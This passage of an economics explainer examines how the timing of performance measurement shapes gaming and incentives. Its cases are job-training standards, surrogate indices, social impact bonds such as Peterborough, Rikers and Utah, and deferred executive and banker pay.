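The later date also seems to have improved the training that centres offered. A 2002 study by Marschke, described in the chapter, found that the 13-week measures encouraged centres to offer more intensive training of the kind that raised long-term earnings. The department then undid this benefit by dropping a measure of cost per job. Centres responded by offering more classroom vocational training, which was expensive and produced the smallest earnings gains of the main types. A later measure can therefore lead centres to choose better training even if it does not better predict which people will benefit.

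Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random date within a fixed window. A centre that did not know the date would have to spread its efforts over the whole window, and the government would not need to make the window longer.

### Does a measure get worse once it counts?

Courty and Marschke argue that a past link between early results and lasting gains is not enough reason for a government to choose a measure. Before the government rewards employment rates, the centres with the highest rates may well be the ones that teach people the most. Once high rates bring in money, centres may find it cheaper to raise them by timing trainees' exits than by teaching. If that takes staff away from training, the highest rates may come from the centres that do the least good.

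This reasoning led to a test that other organisations can use. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) compare a measure's correlation with the true goal before and after the organisation starts to reward the measure. A fall in the correlation suggests gaming. They applied the test to the introduction of the 13-week measures and found evidence of a fall.

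The test is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know how the gaming works, but it can miss some gaming. If every centre inflated its score by the same amount, the correlation would not change. The correlation could also fall without any gaming, for example because the local job market changed. The organisation also needs an estimate of the true goal from both periods, which is the costly information that the early measure was supposed to replace.

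### Combining several early results

Early results can be much more useful if a payer combines several of them and has a control group. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give a method for estimating a programme's late effect from its early ones. The method needs a second dataset that includes both early and late results for the same people, but it doesn't have to record who took part in a programme.

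The researcher first uses the second data set to learn how early results, such as employment and earnings in each quarter, predict the late one. That formula then gives a predicted late result for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the average predictions for the treated and control groups is the estimated late effect. In the simplest version, with two early results, it is

late effect ≈ w₁ × (effect on result 1) + w₂ × (effect on result 2),

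where w₁ and w₂ are the weights that best predict the late result in the second data set.

The method gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** once the researcher allows for people's backgrounds, who received the programme is as good as random.
- **Surrogacy:** the programme affects the late result only through the early results in the index. Among people with the same background and early results, having taken part makes no further difference.
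- **Comparability:** the early results predict the late one in the same way in both data sets.

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. The other two are harder to defend, and a researcher with only these two data sets cannot test them. If surrogacy fails by an unknown amount and the late result has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with a late effect of any size, positive or negative.

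Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California programme called Greater Avenues to Independence, which helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. Staff at its Riverside site urged people to take any job they could get. A nine-year experiment there with 5,445 people found that the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them using the pattern from three other California sites.

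| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result. Assuming that the early effect would persist would have overstated the nine-year result by more than 80%, because Riverside's advantage was large at first and then shrank. The match is encouraging, especially since the other sites emphasised training more and served a noticeably different population. But it comes from one programme, and the experiment's own estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have worked in several studies.

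Six quarters is also much longer than the job-training standards allowed. People typically spent about five months in the programme under the 1982 Act, so a measurement 13 weeks after exit came roughly eight months after enrolment. In the California data, an index built on three or fewer quarters fell well short of the true effect and failed a direct test of the surrogacy assumption.

The control group matters as much as the extra time. The index estimates how much a programme changed early results, while the standards counted everyone with a job, including people who would have found one anyway. A centre that admitted only such people would have scored well whether it was measured at exit, 13 weeks or 18 months. To remove that advantage, a payer must compare participants with similar people outside the programme, which some social impact bonds provide for.

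### What happens if the index becomes the reward?

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose staff had no reason to influence it. In their example of how an index could fail, people who click on an informative advertisement often go on to buy the product, so an index based on clicks would overrate a misleading advertisement that attracts many clicks but no buyers. Process supervision of AI models also relies on early proxies.

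A centre paid on the index would have reason to look for ways to raise it without raising later earnings. Suppose that, in past data, having a job at week 13 is associated with $3,000 more in later earnings. A centre that raises employment at week 13 by 10 percentage points then gets credit for $300 per trainee. If it did so by persuading employers to delay dismissals until week 14, the true effect on later earnings is close to zero. Surrogacy fails because people from this centre who have a job at week 13 later earn less than similar people elsewhere. Comparability also fails if the weights were estimated from data that predate payment on the index.

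Using more early results makes them harder to fake. To fake six quarters of employment and earnings, a centre would have to keep people in paid work for a year and a half, which is already much of what the government wants. But the centre would still do best by concentrating on whichever results cost the least to raise relative to their weight. A payer could guard against this by following a random sample of trainees for several more years and re-estimating the weights, so that a result centres had learned to fake would gradually count for less.

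## When do social impact bonds and pay-for-success contracts measure success?

Social impact bonds often measure success within a year or two, although investors may wait much longer for their money. Some contracts count results for five years or more, but a longer window helps little unless the payer also compares participants with similar people outside the programme. One Utah contract let investors earn money for seven school years in a row from children who may never have needed help.

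### Who pays, and who waits?

In a social impact bond, investors fund a social programme and a government repays them, usually with a profit, if the programme achieves agreed results. Americans usually call this pay for success. A charity or company runs the programme, an intermediary often manages the contract, and an evaluator or auditor checks the results. The UK launched the first bond in 2010. *Examining Social Impact Bonds* (Sjöström, 2025) reports more than 250 worldwide, averaging about $3 million in upfront capital.

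Investors are involved partly because small charities have wages to pay every month and can seldom wait years for their income. A government that pays charities directly by results therefore has to measure something early. Investors have larger reserves, so in theory they can wait longer, which lets the government measure something closer to what it wants. Hevenstone, Fraser and colleagues, in *Why is Impact Measurement Abandoned in Practice?*, list this among the reasons people expected bonds to produce better evidence than earlier payment-by-results contracts.

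Measuring success later costs more because investors charge for waiting. Someone who puts in £1 million and wants 5% a year needs £1.10 million back after two years and £1.63 million after ten. At 12% a year, the highest return available in one Dutch bond that Hevenstone and colleagues studied, the figures are £1.25 million and £3.11 million. Paying later doesn't change how well the participants do, so the later date has to improve the evidence enough to justify the extra cost. Both sides can save money by choosing a result that shows up early and has an obvious cash value. *Have we 'stretched' social impact bonds too far?*, by Economy, Carter and Airoldi, cites critics who say that bonds tend to use such results.

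The investors' wait may also have little effect on the people who do the work. Economy and colleagues found that, among bonds launched in the US and UK up to 2020, providers received their money whatever the results in 36% of US projects but only 1% of UK projects. In most UK projects, though, providers still earned their fees by delivering services, and investors could withhold money if a provider missed interim targets. A front-line worker in Switzerland told Hevenstone and colleagues that the bonus might change something "if it goes in my pocket!" A long settlement delay therefore mainly affects investors, who choose which programmes to fund and how closely to supervise them.

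### Five contracts compared

| Contract | What counted | Measurement window | Comparison group | Result and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterborough prison, England | Reconvictions | 12 months after release | Matched men from other prisons | 9.0% fewer. Investors got their capital back plus just over 3% a year |
| Rikers Island jail, New York | Days back in jail after a new arrest | 12 months after release | Matched teenagers from earlier years | 5.1% more, not statistically significant. The city owed nothing |
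| Utah preschool | School years without special education | Kindergarten to sixth grade | None | In the first year, 109 of 110 children avoided it. Investors received nearly $270,000 |
| Nurse-Family Partnership, South Carolina | Birth outcomes, child injuries, time between births | Birth to about age two | Randomised control group | No significant reduction in poor birth outcomes |
| Supportive housing, Denver | Time in housing, days in jail | Five-year programme | Randomised control group | Met its goals. The city paid about $9.6 million on an $8.6 million investment |

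These contracts differ in far more than their windows, so the table can't show the effect of window length. To measure that effect, a payer would have to randomly assign similar contracts to short and long windows.

### Peterborough and Rikers: one year of results

The Peterborough bond paid for mentoring and other support for men leaving prison after sentences of less than a year. *Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Jolliffe and Hedderman, 2014) compared 936 men from the first group with 9,360 men from other prisons who had similar backgrounds and criminal records. It counted reconvictions in the 12 months after release, with the count finalized at 18 months to give the courts time to deal with cases. A man who stayed out of trouble for 18 months and then returned to crime still counted as a success.

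The investors waited much longer than 18 months. They could earn an early payment if reconvictions fell by 10% in any one group of about 1,000 men, or a final payment if they fell by 7.5% across all the groups. The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* reports a fall of 8.4% in the first group and 9.7% in the second. Both groups missed the 10% target, but the combined fall of 9.0% earned the final payment. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns* reports that the trust and the 16 other investors earned just over 3% a year. They were paid in 2017, more than six years after the service began.

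The two thresholds are a sensible way to combine early and late settlement. A small group is more likely than a large one to appear to improve by luck, so early payment should require a bigger improvement.

The contract also left little room for cream skimming. The evaluators aimed to count every eligible man who left the prison, whether or not he accepted help. They also counted the number of reconvictions rather than the number of men reconvicted, so staff still had a reason to help someone who had already reoffended.

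The comparison was not perfect. When the evaluators tested their method on men released in 2008, two years before the service began, Peterborough's men averaged 1.64 reconvictions each and the matched men averaged 1.71. That 4% gap may have been chance, but if it was real and lasted, it would account for nearly half of the improvement the government paid for.

Because the measurement was so careful, the ministry and Social Finance, which had raised the money, took 11 months to agree on whom to count in the first group and to assemble the data. Meanwhile the government changed its probation policy, introducing compulsory supervision for all prisoners serving short sentences. It then switched the third group of men to an ordinary fee contract. The longer a contract runs, the more likely such a change is before it settles.

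Goldman Sachs agreed to lend $9.6 million for a decision-making course for 16- to 18-year-olds in jail at Rikers Island, and Bloomberg Philanthropies guaranteed $7.2 million of the loan. New York City would repay the loan if the course cut time back in jail by at least 10%. *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program* (Parsons, Weiss and Wei, 2016) found no such reduction. Teenagers held in 2013 spent an average of 37.2 days back in jail in the year after release, compared with 32.8 days for similar teenagers held between 2006 and 2010. Time back in jail also rose by 8% among 19-year-olds, who could not take the course. After adjusting for that trend, the estimated increase among the 16- to 18-year-olds was 5.1%, which was not statistically significant.

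Early measurement was valuable in the Rikers Island social impact bond because it stopped a programme that wasn't working. Social Ventures Australia's *Rikers Island SIB* lists a four-year term, with measurements planned at 12 and 24 months. The programme closed in August 2015, after the first results. If the partners had measured only at 24 months, they would probably have paid for another year.

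But the city cared about much more than one year. Past records suggested that a typical teenager leaving Rikers would spend more than 200 days back in jail over the next six years. The 32.8 days in the first year were about a sixth of that. A course that worked slowly would have failed the test, but Parsons and colleagues found no benefit in any subgroup they examined, so there is little reason to think this course was working slowly.

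### Utah: seven years without a comparison group

The Utah contract had the longest measurement window of the five, but its formula could reward a preschool that had no effect. Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to lend up to $7 million to expand a preschool programme for poor three- and four-year-olds. The programme was meant to save the state money by preparing children better for school, so that they would need less special education.

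A fact sheet on the deal, *The Utah High Quality Preschool Program*, sets out the terms. Children in the preschool took the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, in which a child hears a word and picks the matching picture. The contract treated those who scored below average as likely to need special education. Investors earned $2,470 for each year from kindergarten to sixth grade that one of these children did not receive it, which was 95% of the roughly $2,600 the state paid a district for one child's special education. The amount would drop to $1,040 once the loans and 5% interest were paid off.

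In the first year, Bellwether's *Stone Soup* reports, 595 children attended, the test flagged 110 of them, and only one of those received special education in kindergarten. The payment formula was

$2,470 × (children flagged − flagged children in special education),

which gives $2,470 × 109 = $269,230. This matches Bellwether's figure of nearly $270,000, while Spencer (2018), in *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don’t*, reports a payout of $260,000.

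The formula is right only if all 110 children would have needed special education without the preschool. What the state really saved depends on a different subtraction:

$2,470 × (flagged children who would have needed special education anyway − flagged children who received it).

Suppose 20 of the 110 children would have gone into special education without the preschool. The preschool would then have kept 19 children out, and a fair payment would have been $46,930, but investors would still have received $269,230. If the preschool had made no difference and all 20 had gone into special education, investors would have received $222,300 for the other 90.

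No one knows the true number, because nobody followed a similar group of children who had not attended. But there were good reasons to doubt it was close to 110. The education news site K-12 Dive reports that nine early-education experts reviewed the programme for the *New York Times*, which said the 99% success rate rested on a "faulty assumption". Robert Pianta, dean of the education school at the University of Virginia, told Spencer the rate was "unusually high". Spencer also reports that pupils in the main district spoke close to 200 languages at home. The test measures knowledge of English words, so a child could score low just because they were new to English.

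A longer window makes this error more expensive. A child who was never going to need special education would look like a success every year, and could earn investors up to $17,290 by the end of sixth grade. The same mistake would have cost $2,470 if the contract had stopped after kindergarten. The long window would have helped with a different problem, such as preschool benefits that faded by second grade.

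The payer could have learned much more at modest cost by giving the same test to similar children who had not attended and counting how many later entered special education.

The preschool may still have worked. Spencer reports that in 2015, 33% of low-income fifth graders who had attended preschool in the district were proficient in reading, compared with 21% of those who had not. Those children attended before the bond existed, and their families may also have differed in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive. The deal may also have had political value. Utah's legislature later approved a large increase in spending on early education, and supporters of the bond gave it some of the credit. If they are right, the bond's doubtful success rate matters more.

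### South Carolina: a good comparison and an early result

South Carolina's pay-for-success contract had a comparison group, unlike Utah's. It expanded the Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit low-income, first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child's second birthday. Researchers randomly assigned eligible women to the programme or a control group. *Leveraging integrated data for program evaluation* lists 4,000 mothers in the programme and 2,000 in the control group.

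The trial had three main outcomes, which *Protocol for a randomized controlled trial* defines:

- **A poor birth outcome:** the baby was premature, weighed less than 2,500 grams, was small for its stage of pregnancy, or died shortly before or after birth.
- **A serious injury or sign of abuse or neglect:** the child died or needed medical care for one of these reasons within 24 months.
- **A short gap between births:** the mother had another baby within 21 months.

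Random assignment removes the problem that made Utah's payments hard to interpret. If mothers in the programme do better than the control group by more than chance would explain, the visits are the likely reason. Choosing healthier mothers would not raise the score, because the control group would be healthier too.

It doesn't solve the timing problem, because supporters also expect the programme to improve children's schooling and their mothers' finances, and those benefits take years to appear. According to *Follow-up study on the long-term effectiveness of the home-visiting program “ProKind”*, three earlier American trials of the Nurse-Family Partnership found varied effects, some of them long-term, and researchers followed families in the Denver trial for nine years.

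The same paper reports that nurses in the Denver trial made about seven visits before the birth and 21 after it. If South Carolina's nurses kept a similar schedule, an outcome measured at birth could reflect only the first quarter of their visits. It could not reflect any later help they gave a mother with looking after her child or returning to work.

The trial's results, reported in 2022, showed that the programme had not significantly reduced poor birth outcomes. That is strong evidence against one of its promised early benefits, and a payer that had promised money for healthier births would be right to withhold it. It is much weaker evidence about how the children will do at school. The state could pay for early outcomes because it values them in themselves, or use them to predict later ones, but to use them as predictors it would need separate evidence that the prediction works. The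 researchers also planned to study families' long-term health, education and income. The randomised control group makes this possible long after the contract has settled, if they can still link the families to their records.

### Why governments give up the comparison group

Randomised trials are much more common in US social impact bonds than in UK ones. Economy and colleagues found that 16 of 27 US projects used a randomised trial to decide payment, and three more used another comparison group. None of the 81 UK projects with enough information used a trial, and only two used another comparison group. Most of the other UK projects counted results after the service or compared participants before and after it.

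Many British contracts use a rate card, which lists results and the most the government will pay for each. When a provider documents that a participant has earned a qualification, the investors receive the listed price. This method settles quickly and needs no control group, but the government also pays for qualifications that participants would have earned anyway.

Ten British bonds under a scheme called the Innovation Fund aimed to help young people stay in education or find work. Investors received payments for the agreed outcomes, but Economy and colleagues cite a later evaluation that compared participants with a control group and found that the projects had not achieved this aim. This better evidence came too late to change the payments, which were based on the earlier count of outcomes.

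In one cited study, 48 of 50 completed impact bonds achieved their outcomes and repaid their investors. The Innovation Fund's record suggests that easy targets partly explain this success rate, though investors may also have chosen unusually good programmes.

Hevenstone and colleagues studied five European bonds that helped people into work, interviewing officials, investors and providers in Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the Netherlands. Almost everyone said that measuring impact was a major reason for using a bond, but none of the five bonds produced a sound estimate of it.

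Investors in a German programme would lose their whole investment if it placed 19 young people in work, training or education, and earn 1% a year if it placed 20. The provider stopped recruiting as soon as it reached the target. One investor thought a comparison group was unnecessary because people so disadvantaged would never have found work by themselves.

The Swiss government planned a randomised trial of a programme for refugees, then cancelled the trial and enrolled the control group in the programme. This gave more people a better-funded service, but it also made the target easier to reach, because the target was a fixed number of people in work. Hevenstone and colleagues calculate that this and other changes pushed the programme over the threshold for success.

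The first Dutch contract tried to predict how long participants would have stayed on benefits without help. It relied on 40 years of records, most of which came from a period when people stayed on benefits much longer. The auditors also made a mathematical error that would make almost any result look like a huge saving. For one example participant, they predicted 1,390 days on benefits when the correct calculation gave 80.

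A second Dutch bond used a simpler method, comparing participants with other people on benefits in the same municipality. The control group was easier to employ than the participants, which biased the test against the programme. Even so, participants spent less time on benefits than the control group. But the municipality ended the programme early because jobs had become easier to find on the Dutch side of the border than in Germany, where the programme was sending people to work.

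The interviews point to several motives. Many of those involved believed bonds could reform public services and did not want one bad result to discredit the idea. Politicians wanted successes to announce, and partners who expected to work together again did not want to embarrass one another. Some people thought a pilot could succeed just by showing that the partnership worked. In the UK, local officials also saw bonds as a way to get money from central government, which mattered to them whether or not the programme had an effect.

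Hevenstone and colleagues tried to study all 39 European social impact bonds that targeted employment, but the organizations behind most of them refused to take part. Those that agreed may have been unusually interested in evidence, which makes their failure to produce it more striking. With only five cases, the study can't show how common each motive is.

*The promise and performance of social impact bonds* (2026), a wider review by researchers at King's College London and Vanderbilt University, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that bonds sometimes help organisations work together but can also "institutionalize gaming" and reduce public accountability, and that commitment to robust measurement has faltered. If the people who will benefit from success help decide what counts as success, a contract can build in gaming from the start, even if no provider falsifies a record or turns away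 a difficult client.

The parties may also change the measures partway through a contract, which Sjöström's interviewees said was common. Some changes are reasonable, because a measure may turn out to be impossible to collect. But one interviewee explained that without such changes, "achieving payment triggers will be very difficult". A long contract gives the parties more time to learn which measures work and to replace the ones they are failing.

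### Paying in stages

Payers can avoid choosing between an early measure and a late one by paying for both. The UK's Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017 and had no separate investors, paid contractors for helping long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. Contractors earned a large payment once someone had worked for 26 weeks, or 13 weeks if the government considered that person harder to place. They then earned a smaller payment for every further four weeks the person worked, up to a limit.

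This went well beyond the single 13-week check in the American job-training programme, and it gave contractors a reason to care whether a job lasted. The government also offered higher payments for people who were harder to place. Even so, the official evaluation found that some contractors saw the people closest to getting a job more often than others. The National Audit Office reported in 2014 that contractors planned to spend much less on harder-to-help people than they had proposed in their bids.

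Paying for longer employment could not fix this. It makes a success worth more, but a contractor who thinks someone has almost no chance of finding work will still expect to earn almost nothing by helping them. The higher payments were meant to offset that, but for many people they were evidently too small, or the groups too broad. Front-line workers on the British bond that Hevenstone and colleagues studied similarly reported feeling pressure to choose young people who were likely to produce a payment and to stop helping them once they had.

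Suppose that half of a programme's participants start a job and half of those are still in work a year later. A payer could offer £4,000 for each person in work after a year, or stage the payments, with £800 when someone starts a job and another £2,400 if they are still in work after a year.

| | Single payment | Staged payments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income per participant | £1,000 | £1,000 |
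| Part of that income that arrives early | £0 | £400 |
| Reward for one extra job that soon ends | £0 | £800 |
| Reward for making one short job last a year | £4,000 | £2,400 |

The staged contract costs the payer the same on average but pays the provider 40% of its income early. Without the early payments, a small charity may be unable to accept the contract. But the provider now makes £300 if it spends £500 getting someone into a job that will last a fortnight. It also has less reason to spend money on keeping people in work. The payer can reduce the distortion by making the early payments small, but then the provider has to finance more of the wait.

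One of Sjöström's interviewees, who had worked on several bonds, recommended a version of this: some incentive to measure results in year one, then a better measure with more weight by year five. The same person advised using only one or two measures, since each additional one makes the contract harder to manage.

Supporters also argue that frequent measurement helps managers. If a provider learns in March that clients are dropping out, it can change the service in April instead of reading about the problem in an evaluation three years later. The head of the British provider in Hevenstone and colleagues' study said that investors asked useful questions about results. Fraser, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Backing what works?*, identify better local data as one way bonds might encourage the use of evidence. But of the five English health and care projects they studied that went ahead, only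 two collected data on what would have happened without the service.

Managers can have frequent data without tying payments to it. In the British youth programme, a manager said that investors wanted £100,000 of results every month and that staff were "running around like headless chickens" trying to produce them. A payer could let the provider and investors see monthly figures but base the reward on a later comparison with a control group. Someone would still have to fund the programme until then, but the monthly figures would be more useful for spotting problems because nobody would earn more by inflating them.

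Staged payments are safest when the early result is valuable in itself. In Denver, eight investors put up $8.6 million to house 250 people who were often in jail, according to *Engaging the Most Vulnerable in Supportive Housing*. The city made periodic payments based on how long people stayed housed and how many days they spent in jail. A month of housing keeps someone off the street even if that person later loses the home, so the city's payments for housing did not rely entirely on a prediction of later results.

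The jail measure needed a comparison group because the city selected people for their frequent arrests, and they might have had fewer the next year anyway. Denver's evaluators ran a randomised trial, according to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of their final report. Pagosa Daily Post's *Denver Housing Program So Successful, Federal Government Offers Millions* reports that the city paid $4.5 million for housing stability and $5.1 million for reduced time in jail. It also lists $1 million for the project's success, but this is probably the investors' gain rather than a third payment, because the first two sums already exceed the investment by that amount.

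## Do executives and bankers look further ahead when pay is deferred?

American chief executives invest less when they will soon be able to sell more of their shares. Companies whose shareholders narrowly approved long-term pay also did better afterwards than those whose shareholders narrowly rejected it. The timing of pay therefore seems to affect what executives do. The evidence is much weaker for banks, even though regulators have gone furthest there in requiring deferred pay.

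### How deferred pay works

Companies give executives much of their pay in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. Executives can't sell the shares or use the options until the awards vest, which often takes three to five years. Some awards vest all at once and others in yearly instalments. Companies defer bonuses in a similar way, paying part immediately and holding back the rest for some years. A malus clause lets the company cancel the part it still holds if it discovers, say, misconduct or a failure to manage risk.

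A malus clause makes the wait for a deferred cash bonus a settlement delay as well as a payment delay, because the company can still reduce the amount. Shares have a settlement delay even without one, since their value depends on the share price when the executive can sell. Once the shares vest, an executive who plans to sell them gains from anything that raises the price in the week of the sale. In Stein's model, this incentive corresponds to the fraction of the manager's shares sold at this year's price.

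Researchers summarise the timing of a whole pay package by its duration, which is the average wait for each pound:

duration = (amount₁ × years₁ + amount₂ × years₂ + …) / total pay

Suppose a chief executive receives £1 million in salary and cash bonus, £600,000 in shares that vest after three years, and £400,000 in options that vest after four. The duration is (0 + 1.8 + 1.6)/2 = 1.7 years. If the shares vested in three equal yearly instalments, the duration would fall to 1.4 years. Adding £500,000 of salary to the original package would also reduce it to about 1.4 years, even though no vesting date would change.

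Gopalan and colleagues (2014) introduced a duration measure for executive pay. They found that pay had a longer duration at companies that spent more on research and development, according to *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016). Longer pay duration may encourage research, but boards may also choose long vesting periods because their companies' projects are slow. The measure also includes awards made in the current year, so the same news could affect both those awards and that year's investment. A better test needs a change in the timing of pay that has little to do with the company's current prospects.

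### When shares are about to vest

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen estimated how much of a chief executive's stock and options vested each quarter. That amount depends mostly on what the board granted several years earlier, so the current quarter's investment opportunities are unlikely to explain it. They used American pay data from 2006 to 2010, covering 26,724 company quarters, and compared quarters within the same company.

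When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter. Growth in spending on research, buildings and equipment slowed by an annualised 0.2% of the company's assets. This slowdown equals 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at a median-sized company.

Boards could have produced this result by scheduling shares to vest when they expected few good projects, but only if they could predict this to the quarter, years ahead. The result held when the researchers counted only awards at least two years old. It is harder to rule out that chief executives had been overspending and that a coming share sale made them more disciplined, because the researchers could see how much a company invested but not whether the projects were worthwhile. They found no improvement in sales growth or in costs relative to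 sales, which counts somewhat against a general drive for efficiency.

The companies' statements to investors look more like an effort to raise the share price. Companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in quarters when more shares vested, and chief executives concentrated their share sales just after such guidance. The companies were also more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin, but no more likely to beat them by a wide one.

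These results show what happens when a delay ends, not whether a longer delay would have raised investment. Chief executives held an average of $5.7 million in unvested shares and options, compared with $785,000 vesting in a quarter, so they had a lot to lose from seriously damaging the company. Yet the amount still unvested had no significant relationship with investment growth. A company that moves a vesting date from year three to year five may just postpone the temptation to cut investment.

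### Buybacks and takeovers

Buybacks help to show whether shareholders lose, which is unclear from investment cuts alone. If a company buys its own shares at $20 and they later fall to $18, the remaining shareholders have overpaid, even if the buyback didn't cause the fall. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, therefore looked at share returns after buybacks and takeovers between 2006 and 2015.

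In a typical month, 24.5% of companies bought back shares. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity raised that probability by 1.2 percentage points. It was also associated with lower returns relative to the market after the buyback, by 0.44% in each of the first two years and 0.19% in the third. Companies with more vesting equity were also slightly more likely to announce a takeover, and their returns were about 0.25% lower in each of the next two years.

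These effects are small, roughly 1% of the share price over three years for buybacks, but they are in the direction we would expect from short-termism. Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares soon after the company announced a buyback, although someone who thought the shares were cheap would have had good reason to wait.

The researchers illustrate the problem with Bazaarvoice, a software company that bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust case that forced Bazaarvoice to sell PowerReviews, and the shares dropped below $7. A single case can't show that vesting dates caused the purchase, but even a one-year ban on selling would have left the insiders still holding those shares when the lawsuit was filed.

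Edmans, Fang and Huang suggest banning chief executives from selling shares for a short period after a buyback. This would add a delay where one is most needed, without extending the vesting period for everything else. A ban of a few weeks would remove the gain from a brief jump in price, although much of the underperformance they measured came in the second and third years.

### A wait that suddenly disappeared

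An accounting change in the mid-2000s gave researchers a rare chance to study what happens when companies remove a delay in executives' pay. The rule, FAS 123-R, required American companies to count the cost of stock options as an expense. It also covered options already granted but not yet vested, so companies could avoid a charge by letting those options vest early. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did this. Their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

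The rule took effect in each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005, so a company whose year ended in December had to comply sooner than one whose year ended in March. Companies whose financial years ended late in the calendar year mostly accelerated the vesting of their options in 2005, while those with early year-ends mostly did so in 2006. The two groups were otherwise similar, so Ladika and Sautner could check whether investment fell in 2005 in the first group and in 2006 in the second.

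Investment fell by $14 million at the median company that accelerated its options. Frankfurt School, the business school where Sautner then taught, reports in a summary of the study that one standard deviation more acceleration reduced the investment rate by 41% of its earlier average. The companies then reported higher earnings, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

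Of these tests, this one best isolates the effect of timing, because the options had already been granted and the main change was when executives could cash them in. The effect is much larger than the 11% that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found for ordinary vesting. The two studies measure investment differently, but a bigger effect makes sense because executives whose awards vest on schedule usually have others still locked up, while these executives lost most of their unvested incentives at once.

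The companies chose to accelerate vesting, even if their year-ends largely determined when. Boards that gave up vesting periods to avoid an accounting charge may have supervised their executives less closely than other boards did. The study also measures the harm from removing a delay of a few years, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of extending a delay from five years to seven.

### Narrow votes for long-term pay

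Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, tested a change in the other direction. Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals to give executives more long-term pay, such as shares they can't sell for several years. A company where such a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9%, so comparing the two comes close to a randomized experiment.

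The data covered 808 votes between 1997 and 2012, of which 65 were within five percentage points of passing or failing. On the day of the meeting, the share price rose by an estimated 1.14% when a proposal narrowly passed, relative to when one narrowly failed. Two to four years later, the return on assets had risen by 0.9 percentage points, after a small and statistically insignificant dip in the year of the vote. Spending on research and development rose by about 0.4% of assets, from an average of 3.9%.

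The companies also obtained more patents. A larger share of those patents were among either the most or the least cited in their field, as one would expect if executives had become more willing to back projects that might fail.

The estimated effect on share prices is based on relatively few votes. It ranges from 0.68% to 2.28%, depending on how close a vote has to be to be included, and the highest estimate comes from 19 votes. The proposals were not binding, and Flammer and Bansal could not see which boards carried them out, although long-term pay did rise substantially afterwards.

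The votes also changed more than the timing of pay. In the year before the vote, the median chief executive in the sample received no long-term pay by the study's measure. For many companies, passing the proposal may have meant introducing share awards or raising total pay, rather than making existing awards vest later. The study is good evidence for having some long-term pay, at least at companies that attract activist shareholders, but it can't show how many years executives should wait for it.

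### Did deferral make banks safer?

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators worried that bankers had collected bonuses on profits that later turned into losses. Kolasinski and Yang found some evidence for this, according to *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026). In their study, American financial institutions whose chief executives could cash out their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and a higher risk of financial distress. But a board that wanted more risk might also have chosen quicker payouts, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests. Shareholders may themselves have wanted the risk, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' model.

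In 2010 the European Union adopted rules that made banks defer part of their senior staff's bonuses for at least three years, and the UK put these rules into its Remuneration Code. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), whose results De Angelis and colleagues summarise, found that British banks' contribution to risk in the financial system then fell relative to that of other British companies. The improvement disappeared when they compared British banks with banks in the EU or the US, so the fall in risk may have had little to do with deferral. This doesn't prove that deferral failed, because banks everywhere faced new rules at the time, including similar pay rules in the EU.

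The economists Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan simulated how deferring and capping bonuses affect bankers' risk-taking. In their simulation, deferral made no material difference, while caps reduced risk-taking. One reason to expect this is that a cap limits what a banker can gain from a lucky gamble, whereas a delay doesn't change the amount. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, however, and deferral should matter more when a bank is likely to discover bad bets in time to cancel the bonus.

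By contrast, the UK's removal of its bonus cap in October 2023 changed the size of bonuses but not their timing. De Angelis and colleagues compared British banks with EU banks, which still had a cap. Top managers' total pay rose by about 19% at the British banks. The researchers found little evidence that the risk of extreme losses had increased, but the banks' share prices became noticeably more sensitive to the overall market.

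### Britain shortens the wait

In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's banks, cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers from seven years to four. The PRA (2025) announced this as a cut from eight years to four because it included the period of up to a year that bankers previously had to hold deferred shares after they vested. Bankers can now start receiving deferred pay in instalments after one year instead of three.

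The PRA wrote in *PS21/25* (2025) that it was shortening deferral periods to bring Britain closer to most other countries with such rules and to help British banks recruit. It also hoped that banks would pay less in salary and more in bonuses, which they can reduce when things go wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues' model predicts that long deferral will push up salaries, but the bonus cap had also encouraged banks to raise them, so higher salaries can't be attributed to deferral alone.

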